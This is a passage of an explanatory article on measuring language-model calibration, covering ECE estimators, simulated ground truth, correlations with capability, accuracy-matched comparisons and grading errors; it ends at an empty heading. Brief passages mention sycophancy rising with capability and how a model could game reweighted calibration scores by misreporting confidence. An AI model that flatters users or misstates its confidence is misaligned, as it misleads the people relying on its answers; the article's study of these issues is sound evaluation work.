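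Suppose two neighboring answers each have confidence 0.9 and a true accuracy of 0.8. A correct answer has a residual of 0.1 and a wrong one has a residual of −0.9. The expected product of the two residuals is 0.64 × 0.01 − 0.32 × 0.09 + 0.04 × 0.81 = 0.01, which is the square of the true gap. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the average value of their estimator, rankECE, never exceeds the true squared error, and is only slightly below it unless the gap changes erratically with confidence.

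### How Berta and colleagues built a known truth

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE against other estimators on tabular datasets, such as census or bank records. Of these, 22 had two possible labels and 21 had three or more. Each dataset had predictions from eight kinds of model, which gave 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers.

For each classifier, they first learned a realistic calibration curve from at least 8,000 predictions with real labels. They used TabICLv2, a general-purpose model for tabular data, which can learn curves that fall as well as rise. They avoided CatBoost because V-ECE, their own estimator, uses it for recalibration, and using it here would have favored V-ECE. Then they took a separate set of the classifier's predictions and replaced the real labels with new ones drawn from the learned curve's probabilities. The learned curve is therefore the true calibration curve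 for the new labels, so the true calibration error is known exactly. They drew the labels three times and ran every estimator on each draw.

On the binary classifiers, the median V-ECE was 84% of the true error, compared with 133% for ordinary ECE with 15 equal-width bins and 121% with equal-mass bins. V-ECE overestimated the true error on 27% of the draws, and equal-width ECE did so on 88%. On the multiclass classifiers, V-ECE was clearly the most accurate of the five estimators tested. An older kernel-based estimator typically gave more than twice the true error.

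The comparison with the debiased estimator is less clear. The article's text says V-ECE is significantly more accurate for squared binary errors, but its detailed table gives the debiased estimator a slightly smaller average error (0.09 against 0.11) and marks the difference as not significant. On this scale, 1 would mean being the worst estimator every time.

Most of the binary classifiers were also very well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, and the upward bias of ECE matters most when the true error is that small. For a language model that is off by 0.24, like the one in *The Confidence Trap*, a few hundred answers give a usable ECE with any of these methods.

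### Biased estimates can still rank models well

Many leaderboard readers want to know which model is better calibrated, and a less biased estimate of calibration error doesn't necessarily rank models more accurately. Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models of each binary dataset by true error and by estimated error. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.73 for a kernel-smoothed ECE, which overestimated the error on 87% of the draws, and 0.62 for V-ECE. The detailed table gives higher values, 0.78 and 0.66, with about the same gap. In that table, ordinary equal-width ECE reached 0.79 and identified the best-calibrated model 59% of the time, compared with 32% for V-ECE and 12.5% for a random choice.

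Berta and colleagues explain that an overestimate shared by all the models does not change their order. V-ECE may also lose some information when it replaces negative estimates with zero, which can leave several models tied. It made this replacement on 83 of 528 binary draws. On the multiclass datasets, V-ECE ranked the models best, with a correlation of 0.82 for the absolute error.

So bias affects the ECE values more than the ranking of the models, as long as the models are tested on the same number of answers and spread their confidences in similar ways. In the table of expected ECEs above, a perfectly calibrated model gets 0.08 on 300 answers, while a model whose calibration is off by 0.05 gets 0.052 on 3,000 answers, so comparing the two figures would rank the worse model first. Even on tests of equal size, a constant forecast can get a better ECE than a forecast of the true probabilities.

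The ranking in *ConfidenceBench* deserves more trust than the values. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use 10 equal-width bins, warn that the results are sensitive to this choice, and add kernel-smoothed diagrams as a check.

### When the label is itself a probability

The simulations so far mark every answer right or wrong, but sometimes a researcher has a probability for each question instead. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model the same question 100 times and uses the share of correct answers as the target for the model's confidence.

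Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, adapts ECE to such labels by replacing each bin's accuracy with the average of its probability labels:

SMECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average labelₖ − confidenceₖ|

Estimating each label from many answers to the same question removes most of the noise. Suppose a model's confidence on every question equals its chance of answering correctly, and its 300 answers again fall into 15 bins of 20 with accuracy near 0.7. The expected ECE is 0.08, while the expected SMECE is about 0.008 with labels estimated from 100 answers per question.

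Leznik argues against ECE on the grounds that it ranks models wrongly when labels are probabilities. In the simulation, the true probability rises along an S-shaped curve as an input goes from −3 to 3. Of the five models, one reports the true probability, one is overconfident, one is underconfident, one adds 0.15 to every probability, and one guesses at random. Leznik compared all ten pairs of models in 1,000 repetitions. With the flattest curve, where most cases are quite uncertain, ECE ordered 40% of the pairs correctly, compared with 90% for SMECE.

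The result depends on how Leznik made the right-or-wrong labels for ECE. The simulation labels every case with a true probability above one half as 1 and every other case as 0, rather than drawing labels at random. A case with a probability of 0.6 therefore always gets the label 1, so a model that says 0.6 is underconfident about these labels and its ECE should be above zero. More data can't remove this error. With a steeper curve, the ECE of the model that reports the true probability stayed at 0.115 from 500 cases to 10,000.

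Leznik acknowledges that with randomly drawn labels this ECE would go to zero as the sample grows. With the ranking experiment's 1,000 cases, it would be about 0.03, while the other four models have true errors of about 0.10 to 0.25, so ECE would almost always rank the right model first. The 40% figure is therefore a reason not to round probabilities to 0 or 1 before calculating ECE, but it isn't evidence that ECE fails on ordinary outcomes.

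SMECE's perfect score for the best model isn't evidence either, because the label and the prediction come from the same formula and their difference is zero by construction. The "correct" order is also partly a matter of judgment. Leznik ranks the overconfident model above the one that adds 0.15, although the overconfident model has a larger average gap with the flattest curve (0.177 against 0.150). SMECE orders this pair by the size of the gap, which accounts for its missing 10%.

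The source of the probability labels also matters. One of Leznik's examples is a radiologist who is 70% confident that a tumor is malignant. If the radiologist is habitually overconfident and a model copies that overconfidence exactly, the model's SMECE is zero. The score then measures agreement with the radiologist, and only biopsy results could show whether either of them is calibrated.

### Ambiguous and mistaken labels

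When people disagree about a label, the usual practice is to take a majority vote. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulates how this affects calibration. The simulated data form three clusters. Two have a clear label, and in the middle one 70% of annotators choose one label and 30% choose another, so the majority vote there always gives the 70% label.

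They then recalibrated a model by temperature scaling (dividing its raw scores by a constant), fitted to the majority labels. The ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn at random from the annotators' choices. The correction had pushed confidence in the middle cluster towards 100%, although only 70% of annotators would agree. If the clusters are equally common, overconfidence of 30 percentage points on a third of the cases contributes 10 points to the ECE, close to the 9.64% they measured.

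The right ECE depends on the question. If the 30% are mistaken, the majority label is the better target. If the question has no single right answer, for example because readers interpret an ambiguous sentence differently, a confidence near 100% misleads anyone who takes it as the chance that another reader would agree.

Annotators can also be wrong about a question that has a definite answer. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that even a majority vote may not remove the resulting bias. Suppose a grader marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right. If a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers with 0.9 confidence and half with 0.6, its accuracy in the two groups would appear to be 0.82 and 0.58. Its measured ECE would approach 0.05 as the number of answers grew, which is the same ECE as the overconfident model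 had in the 100-answer example.

If the grader's error rates are known, the correction is simple. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the grader marks right, and b the share of right answers that it marks right. Then

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − a) / (b − a)

For the group at 0.9, this gives (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9. Hanada and Futami apply the correction in every bin and show that the remaining error is at most the sum of three terms, which come from binning, sampling and using the wrong error rates for the grader. Dividing by b − a, which is 0.8 here, also increases the sampling noise by a quarter.

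The correction assumes that a and b are the same at every confidence level. A judge model that is more lenient towards confident-sounding answers would violate this assumption. Hanada and Futami's method can estimate the error rates from two or more graders without true labels, but only if the graders make mistakes independently. Judge models with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

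### When a metric's author designs the simulation

Most of these simulations come from people who were proposing a metric, and the true calibration curve they choose can determine which metric performs best. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed a kernel-based estimator that worked well in their own simulation. Roelofs and colleagues found that, of the seven estimators they compared, it had by far the largest bias when the true curves were fitted to real image classifiers and the smallest when the simulated models were perfectly calibrated.

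Chatterjee and Barber adapt a theorem that shows why no simulation can validate an estimator for every model. Suppose a model's confidences all lie very close to 0.5 but never repeat exactly. Every answer might have a 50% chance of being right, or each exact confidence value might be either always right or always wrong, in no discernible pattern. A finite test looks the same in both cases, but the squared calibration error is almost 0 in the first and about 0.25 in the second. Any estimator must therefore be off by about 0.125 in at least one of them, however large the test. Real calibration curves are probably much smoother, but a simulation can only show that an estimator works on curves like the ones simulated.

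We can partly test how realistic those curves are. Roelofs and colleagues compared the ECE of their artificial models with that of the real classifiers and judged the two relatively close. For individual classifiers, the simulated value ranged from 15% below the real one to 39% above it. Berta and colleagues warn that their learned curves may contain errors that make them rougher than real ones, and that other kinds of data may show different patterns.

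Simulations designed by a new metric's authors still deserve some weight, especially when the authors construct the ground truth with a method that none of the competing metrics uses and report where the new metric loses, as Berta and colleagues did. Findings that recur in a rival's simulation are stronger evidence. Equal-mass bins beat equal-width bins on image classifiers in 2020 and again on tabular data in 2026, in a study that was promoting neither type of bin. The debiased estimator did well in both studies.

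Neither study used confidences from language models, which often state only a few round percentages. Equal-mass bins can't divide such answers evenly without splitting ties, and the basic version of rankECE assumes that no two confidences are equal. A tester can still adapt the method by keeping the confidences a chatbot gave and simulating only the outcomes. Simulating them from several plausible calibration curves, including one that falls at high confidence, would show how much the chosen metric differs from the true calibration error on a test of that size.

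## Whether the score tracks accuracy instead

More knowledgeable models do better on many tests, including some meant to measure calibration or honesty. To find out whether a metric measures anything beyond accuracy, researchers have correlated its scores with general ability across many models and compared models after adjusting for differences in accuracy.

### Correlations with general ability

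In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models (trained only to continue text) on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They standardised the scores and calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. This component accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models. They used each model's value on the component as its capability score.

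Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings. They flipped the sign for benchmarks where a lower score means a safer model, so a positive correlation means that more capable models score as safer. For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. They treat any correlation below 0.4 as low.

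| Metric | Correlated with | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | capability score | 0.812 | 0.697 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | capability score | −0.668 | −0.656 |
| Brier score | accuracy | 0.955 | 0.986 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | accuracy | 0.201 | 0.025 |

The last two rows use accuracy instead of the capability score. The figures for chat models come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The Brier score ranks models almost exactly as accuracy does, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the part of the score that doesn't measure calibration. They conclude that the Brier score is misleading for comparing models and recommend the root-mean-square calibration error instead.

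Their Brier score averages the squared error over all the answer options, while the version in *ConfidenceBench* uses only the stated confidence in the chosen answer and whether that answer was right. A calibrated model that gives 70% to one of four options and 10% to each of the others has an expected score of 0.12 over all options, which is better than a random guesser's 0.1875. On the right-or-wrong version, the model's expected score is 0.21, which is worse than the guesser's, still 0.1875. The correlation of 0.955 therefore may not hold for a chatbot that states one percentage per answer.

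The evidence that calibration error is independent of accuracy is weaker than the evidence against the Brier score. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.55, so a moderate correlation is still possible. Stronger evidence is that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which suggests that the metric depends on how developers train a model and not just on its knowledge. A low correlation also doesn't establish that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues note, because a metric that returned random numbers would have one too.

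### TruthfulQA as a measure of honesty

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues used the multiple-choice version. Its scores have a correlation of 0.812 with capability, which is higher than the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. Their correlation with the amount of computation used in training is 0.831. Researchers nevertheless often cite the score as evidence of truthfulness or even of honesty.

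The correlation was still 0.697 among base models, which imitate text from the internet, including its misconceptions. A larger base model could have been better at imitating those misconceptions and therefore less truthful.

TruthfulQA scores may correlate highly with capability because more capable models hold fewer misconceptions. If so, the score is a valid measure of misconceptions. The objection is to calling it a measure of honesty, because TruthfulQA marks honest errors as failures.

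Sycophancy, or repeating the answer a user prefers, is closer to dishonesty, and it got worse as models became more capable. If the correlations with capability, 0.812 for TruthfulQA and −0.668 for resistance to sycophancy, come from the same 26 models, the two scores must be negatively correlated with each other, somewhere between −0.11 and −0.98. A developer could therefore make a model look more or less honest by choosing which score to report. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) notes that honesty doesn't rise with general capability on the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's statements with its beliefs.

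These correlations also depend on the range of models in the study, which included a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Almost any test that requires reading will rank such models by ability. Among models of similar ability, the correlation could be much lower, and a difference in TruthfulQA scores might then reflect something other than ability.

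### Latent factors

Latent-factor models assume that a few unobserved traits produce the scores on many tests, rather than summarizing ability in one number. They treat each score as a weighted sum of the traits plus an error specific to the test. The weight on each trait, called a loading, is how much the test depends on that trait. If an honesty benchmark loads mainly on the same trait as the knowledge tests, it has little discriminant validity.

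Kearns fitted such factor models to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, most of them reasoning puzzles. In the ordinary version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and parameter count predicted about 47% of the differences between language models on that factor. Ren and colleagues' capability score is similar, and it had a correlation of 0.965 with training compute among base models.

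Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size a cause of ability:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

The model also assumes that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises, because scores level off near chance at the bottom and near 100% at the top. The largest factor now accounts for 41% of the shared variation and the second for 36%. The model's Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, is 218,743, compared with 222,038 without the size term (lower is better).

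The S-shaped curve seems to have removed the dominant factor that stood for size, though Kearns credits the new model. The version with the curve and no size term split the variation almost identically, at 41% and 37%. The gain in prediction is also uncertain. When Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it, the average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for a method based on principal components. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single task accounts for about 70% of it.

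In a simpler step of the same analysis, Kearns predicted each task score from model size, subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Anyone with two honesty benchmarks could do the same. If the benchmarks' scores no longer correlated after this step, their original correlation would have come from size.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied factor analysis to the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, adjusting for each question's difficulty and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones. Three factors explained 77% of the variation in these abilities. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, formed a factor that they call truthfulness. Its correlation with a factor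 for strictness in refusing was only 0.01.

This is evidence that TruthfulQA doesn't measure caution. It can't show that TruthfulQA measures something other than knowledge, because none of the eight benchmarks was a capability test. The three factors also match how the benchmarks are graded. The four benchmarks in the refusal factor all use language models as graders, the two in the truthfulness factor use a trained classifier and a text-similarity model, and the two in the third factor use simple text matching. Campbell and Fiske's warning about shared methods applies here, and regrading all eight benchmarks the same way would show whether the same factors still appear.

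Including capability tests in the same analysis helps show whether a score tracks accuracy, but small samples make the result unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, included MMLU as a reference. MMLU's loading on the main component was 0.74 when scores were made comparable and 0.42 with developer-reported scores. The component explained 48.7% of the variation with ordinary correlations and 40.8% with rank correlations. A comparison with random data did not support keeping any factor, so the audit did not infer a general safety trait. By contrast, *Pressure Reveals Character* reports a general factor across 37 alignment behaviors.

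Desai and colleagues compare pairs of benchmarks using results on individual questions. For each pair, they fit one statistical model that gives each language model a single trait for both benchmarks, and another that gives it a separate trait for each. They hide 20% of the results and check which statistical model predicts them better. If separate traits predict no better for an honesty benchmark and a trivia quiz, it is hard to distinguish what the two measure. The method assumes that each benchmark measures a single trait, so such a result is only a reason to look more closely.

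### Accuracy-controlled evaluation

None of these analyses shows how two models would compare if they were equally accurate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make that comparison in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, using a method they call accuracy-controlled evaluation.

They start with a model that has accuracy a and gives every answer the same confidence q. Then

ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

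Suppose two models always state 0.9, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.3, although they express the same confidence. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that ECE mixes calibration with accuracy. Higher accuracy doesn't always lower ECE, though. If both models always stated 0.5, the more accurate one would have the higher ECE, 0.3 compared with 0.1.

They prove a similar result for confidences that vary. Suppose two models have the same distribution of confidence on right answers, with mean μ₁, and the same distribution on wrong answers, with mean μ₀. If both models are overconfident in every bin, the less accurate model's ECE is higher by the difference in accuracy times (1 − μ₁ + μ₀). For example, if μ₁ is 0.9 and μ₀ is 0.8, models with accuracies of 80% and 60% have ECEs of 0.08 and 0.26.

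The experiments compared pairs within the same model family. Three pairs differed in size: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. In five other pairs, the same model answered with and without extended reasoning, or with high and low reasoning effort. Two of the question sets were factual (FreshQA and TriviaQA), and three required more reasoning (GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro). Confidence came from stated percentages, P(True) and self-consistency.

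Across 40 points, from eight model pairs on five datasets, the gap in accuracy correlated with the gap in ECE at −0.670, so the more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE. The 95% interval is −0.81 to −0.45, which is probably too narrow because many of the points share models or questions.

Yang and colleagues then match each pair in three ways:

- Shared outcomes: keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This kept a median of 78% of the questions.
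- Reweighting: keep all the answers, but give the more accurate model's right answers less weight and its wrong answers more, until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
- Common answers: have both models rate the same pool of answers, made up of what each of them had said.

A ranking reversal occurs when the model with the better raw score has the worse score after matching. For pairs that differed in size, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the confidence source, metric and matching. For pairs that differed in reasoning, it reached 65%, with self-consistency and common answers. The highest rates come from few cases. Three size pairs and five datasets make 15 comparisons, so a rate of 53% is eight reversals. Reversals were much rarer when accuracy differed by less than 10 percentage points.

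Of the 720 comparisons, 265 reversed. Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times to check how many reversals could be due to chance, and 122 of the 265 stayed reversed in at least 95% of the resamples. When any change of sign counted, 72% of the 120 combinations of models, dataset and confidence source had a reversal in ECE under at least one way of matching. That fell to 26% when both the raw gap and the matched gap had to be clearly different from zero. Sampling noise therefore explains many of the reversals, but not all.

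### Why the two studies differ about calibration error

Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between accuracy and calibration error, and Yang and colleagues found −0.67. The signs differ only because Ren and colleagues reversed theirs. In both studies, more accurate models tended to have lower calibration errors, but the correlation was stronger in Yang and colleagues' study.

Part of the difference between the two results comes from the choice of models and statistic. Ren and colleagues ranked models from many developers, whose training methods affect calibration in ways unrelated to accuracy. Yang and colleagues correlated the differences within pairs of models from one family, which removes much of that variation and makes the effect of accuracy easier to see.

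The source of confidence seems to matter most. Ren and colleagues used the probability that a model gives to its chosen option. Yang and colleagues' detailed results list seven of their eight pairs on five datasets, or 35 comparisons for each of their own confidence sources. Counting how often the more accurate model had the lower raw ECE gives this:

| Confidence source | More accurate model had the lower ECE |
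|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 27 of 35 |
| P(True) | 20 of 35 |
| Self-consistency | 14 of 35 (one tie) |

The more accurate model usually has the lower ECE when confidence comes from stated percentages, but more often has the higher ECE when confidence comes from self-consistency. The formula for constant confidence suggests why. Models often state a high percentage even when they are wrong, so the confidence q barely changes and the ECE is close to q − a, which falls as accuracy a rises. Agreement among repeated answers drops when a model is unsure, so a less accurate model also has lower confidence and its ECE need not be higher. Whether calibration error tracks accuracy therefore depends on the confidence source, and a tester has to check it for the one in use.

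### How a perfectly calibrated model loses

You can test reweighting on models whose calibration is known. Suppose model A always states a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, and model B always states 0.65 and is right 60% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, and B has an ECE of 0.05.

Bringing A down to 60% accuracy means weighting each right answer by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and each wrong answer by 0.4/0.1 = 4. Out of 100 answers, the 90 right ones now count as 60 and the 10 wrong ones as 40. A's confidence is still 0.9, so its reweighted ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. B's ECE stays at 0.05, so B now ranks above A. This would count as a ranking reversal, although the raw ranking was correct.

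The same thing happens to any calibrated model. Among answers with confidence c, the odds of being right are c/(1 − c) if the model is calibrated. Reweighting from accuracy a to a lower accuracy t changes them to

c/(1 − c) × [t/(1 − t)] / [a/(1 − a)]

The last factor is below 1, so the model looks overconfident at every confidence strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a calibrated model that gives half its answers with 0.9 confidence and half with 0.6 has an accuracy of 75%. If we reweight its answers so that accuracy is 50%, it appears to be right 75% of the time at 0.9 and 33% of the time at 0.6, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.22.

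Something similar may have happened with Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro. Using self-consistency, the 72-billion-parameter model had 71.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.063, while the 7-billion-parameter model had 49.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.136. Reweighting raised the larger model's ECE to 0.194 and reversed the ranking. A user of these two models would still find the larger one's confidence closer to its accuracy.

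Yang and colleagues defend reweighting in an appendix by comparing it with methods for removing confounders from medical or social data. In this comparison, the model is the treatment, the calibration loss is the outcome, and whether an answer is right is the confounder. They assume "conditional exchangeability", meaning that if accuracy changed, the confidences on right answers would stay comparable, and so would those on wrong answers. This assumption fails for a calibrated model, a case the appendix doesn't discuss. If A's accuracy fell to 60% and it remained calibrated, its stated confidence would drop from 0.9 to 0.6. A confounder also has to influence which treatment someone gets, but here whether an answer is right depends on which model gave it.

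A similar problem occurs in weather and economic forecasting. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) showed that even the most skilful forecasts can look bad when people judge them only after extreme events. The problem comes from selecting cases by outcome rather than by forecast. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise advises evaluators to group forecasts by predicted value and average the outcomes in each group, as ECE does. It also warns that selecting by outcome gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Reweighting would reward model A for misreporting in the same way, because stating 0.6 for every answer would give it a reweighted ECE of 0 but a real ECE of 0.3.

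Which model scores better also depends on the accuracy at which they are matched. Reweighting B up to 90% accuracy instead gives B an ECE of 0.25 and leaves A's at 0. A has the lower ECE at any matched accuracy above 77.5%, and B does at any below it. Matching at the lower accuracy, as Yang and colleagues do, favors the model with lower stated confidence.

### Which question each comparison answers

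The table scores A and B in several ways. For shared outcomes, it assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently.

| Comparison | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECE | how far confidence is from accuracy on these questions | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reweighted to 60% accuracy | how far off confidence would be if 40% of answers were wrong and the confidence given to right and wrong answers stayed the same | 0.30 | 0.05 |
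| Reweighted to 90% accuracy | the same, with 10% of answers wrong | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shared outcomes | how far off confidence is where both models are right or both are wrong | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone deciding whether to take a model's percentages at face value needs the raw ECE. If two models both state 0.9, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, the more accurate model is better calibrated, so its lower ECE is fair.

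Reweighting shows more about why a score improved, especially when both models are badly overconfident. On FreshQA, the smaller Qwen2.5 model had 21.4% accuracy and the larger one had 38.7%. Their ECEs were 0.533 and 0.423 when they stated their confidence as percentages. If both were overconfident throughout, their average confidences were about 75% and 81%, so the larger model had a lower error because it was right more often, even though it stated higher confidence. After reweighting, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.568 and 0.584. These results don't support the claim that scaling up made the model better at recognising its own mistakes.

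Having models rate a common set of answers avoids the problem with calibrated models. The answers keep their natural weights, so a model that is calibrated on the whole pool gets an error of zero. But a model can be good at judging its own answers and bad at judging another model's, or the reverse, so Yang and colleagues treat this comparison as a diagnostic. They recommend reweighting as the default, which is hard to justify when it penalises perfect calibration. Reporting raw ECE, accuracy and AUROC together would provide most of the same information without that penalty.

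AUROC controls for accuracy in one sense, because changing the proportions of right and wrong answers, without changing the confidences within each group, leaves it the same on average. But it still depends on how hard the questions are. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared models in English and 16 African languages, and plotted AUROC against accuracy for 287 model-language combinations. The points lay close to one curve, and a model that was 10 percentage points more accurate had an AUROC about 0.06 higher.

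Grimbly's main comparison used token probabilities from seven models on translated MMLU questions. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The questions may have been harder for the models in those languages, which could explain part of the gap, so Grimbly matched accuracy by keeping only the hardest English questions, judged by the error rates of up to 5,226 other models. The gap nearly vanished, because confidence ranked answers poorly on hard English questions too. As a control, Grimbly matched accuracy by removing correct English answers at random, which is expected to leave the gap unchanged because it doesn't change which kinds of question remain.

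A third comparison matched questions by difficulty in English, and most of the gap returned. The models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every difficulty level, so the remaining gap could reflect weaker confidence or questions that were harder for the models in those languages. Grimbly therefore recommends reporting a difficulty-adjusted gap alongside the raw one, and stating which English questions and difficulty score were used to calculate it.

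## Re-scoring the same models with other graders, wordings and metrics

Every calibration figure depends on the evaluator's choice of grading program, prompt wording and metric. To learn how much one of these choices matters, a researcher can change it alone, keeping the models and, where possible, their answers fixed, and recalculate the scores. Unlike matching models for accuracy, which also reverses some rankings, re-scoring doesn't change how much each answer counts.

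If a conclusion changes when the same models are re-scored with a different grader, wording or metric, it depended partly on that choice. If it stays the same, it is reliable in Campbell and Fiske's sense, but it could still be wrong, because two graders can make the same mistakes.

Most of these studies compare confidence methods, which are different ways of computing a confidence for the same answers. Many of these methods produce an uncertainty score that can be far above 1, so researchers usually compare them by AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

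### How a grader turns text into right or wrong

ROUGE-L, a common correctness function, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The grader marks an answer right if its F1 reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

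Suppose the reference answer is "Roberta Flack" and a model writes "The singer of both songs was Roberta Flack". Recall is 1 but precision is 2/8, so F1 is 0.4. The wrong answer "Roberta Smith" has an F1 of 0.5, so any threshold low enough to count the correct sentence as right also counts the wrong name as right.

Other word-overlap graders can fail on short answers. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of words, and BLEU counts matching groups of up to four. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that a widely used implementation scores an answer zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than two words (for ROUGE-2) or four (for BLEU). Most references in the question sets the paper examined have only one or two words.

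Embedding-based graders such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the answer and the reference, while a judge model is given the question, the reference and the answer and outputs yes or no. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) had four people mark each of 450 answers to factual questions and compared these marks with the verdicts of automatic graders. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

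| Grader | Kappa with each of the four people | Correlation of verdict with answer length |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 | −0.7 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | 0.13 to 0.16 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore, a model trained to compare texts | 0.82 to 0.87 | −0.1 |
| Prompted judge model | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.0 |

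The people agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, so the judge model agreed with a person about as well as another person would. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, which several earlier papers had used, gave no agreement on these answers. Recall did much better because extra words don't lower it, but a model could exploit that by listing several answers along with the right one.

### Random grading errors

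Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on each answer with probability p, regardless of what the answer is. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If the true AUROC is 0.80 and 10% of the labels are flipped, the measured AUROC is 0.74. Consider a pair of answers, one marked right and the other marked wrong. Both labels are correct 81% of the time, and the answer marked right then has the higher confidence in 80% of pairs. Both labels are flipped 1% of the time, and the answer marked right then has the higher confidence in only 20% of pairs. In the other 18%, both answers are really right or both are really wrong, so the answer marked right has the higher confidence half the time. The measured AUROC is therefore 0.81 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.74.

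Random errors therefore pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so on a large test they don't change the ranking of the methods. Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUROC "unbiased" in this case, which is true of the ranking but not of the values.

The derivation assumes that half the answers are right. If a model is instead right 90% of the time, a grader that flips 10% of the labels correctly marks 90 of every 1,000 answers as wrong and mistakenly marks another 90 as wrong. Half of the answers marked wrong are then right, and a true AUROC of 0.80 falls to about 0.65. With the same grader, a model with 50% accuracy and a true AUROC of 0.75 would get 0.70, so it would rank above the first model even though its true AUROC is lower.

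### Errors shared by the grader and the confidence method

Systematic errors are worse because they can change the ranking of methods even on a single model. Ielanskyi and colleagues extend their formula to a grader that always mislabels the same answers. The damage then depends on how many answers it mislabels and on whether a method ranks those answers as well as the others. But the formula still assumes that a pair with one flipped label is equally likely to be ranked either way, which is false when the grader's mistakes are related to the confidence.

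Santilli and colleagues study this harder case, where answer length affects both the confidence score and the grader. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, and in their data its correlation with length was −0.9. ROUGE-L F1 also falls with length. A confidence method and a grader that both penalize long answers will give correlated scores whether or not the answers are right.

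Grading errors that depend on answer length can reverse the ranking of two confidence methods, as a small example shows. A model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and half of each are right. The first method gives every short answer a higher confidence than every long one. Its true AUROC is 0.5, since length carries no information about correctness here. If the grader marks 10 of the 25 correct long answers as wrong, it accepts 25 short and 15 long answers and rejects 25 short and 35 long ones, so the measured AUROC rises to 0.60. The second method ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.60. The same grading errors lower its measured AUROC to 0.58, which ranks it below the first method.

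Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they tested eight confidence methods on four models and four question sets. Length alone, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive with real methods under the word-overlap and embedding-based graders but came last under the judge models. The grader can also directly affect the confidence method. A classifier trained to predict ROUGE-L grades produced confidences that had a −0.7 correlation with length, while the confidences from one trained on a judge model's grades had no correlation with length.

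For this reason, they recommend using judge models after checking them against human labels on each new task. Low length bias doesn't rule out other shared errors. They suggest that vocabulary and writing style could cause such errors when a judge marks the answers of a model that expresses its confidence in words. If the judge is more lenient towards an assured tone, stated confidence will look more informative than it is, and comparing answer lengths wouldn't reveal this.

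### Picking a favorable grader

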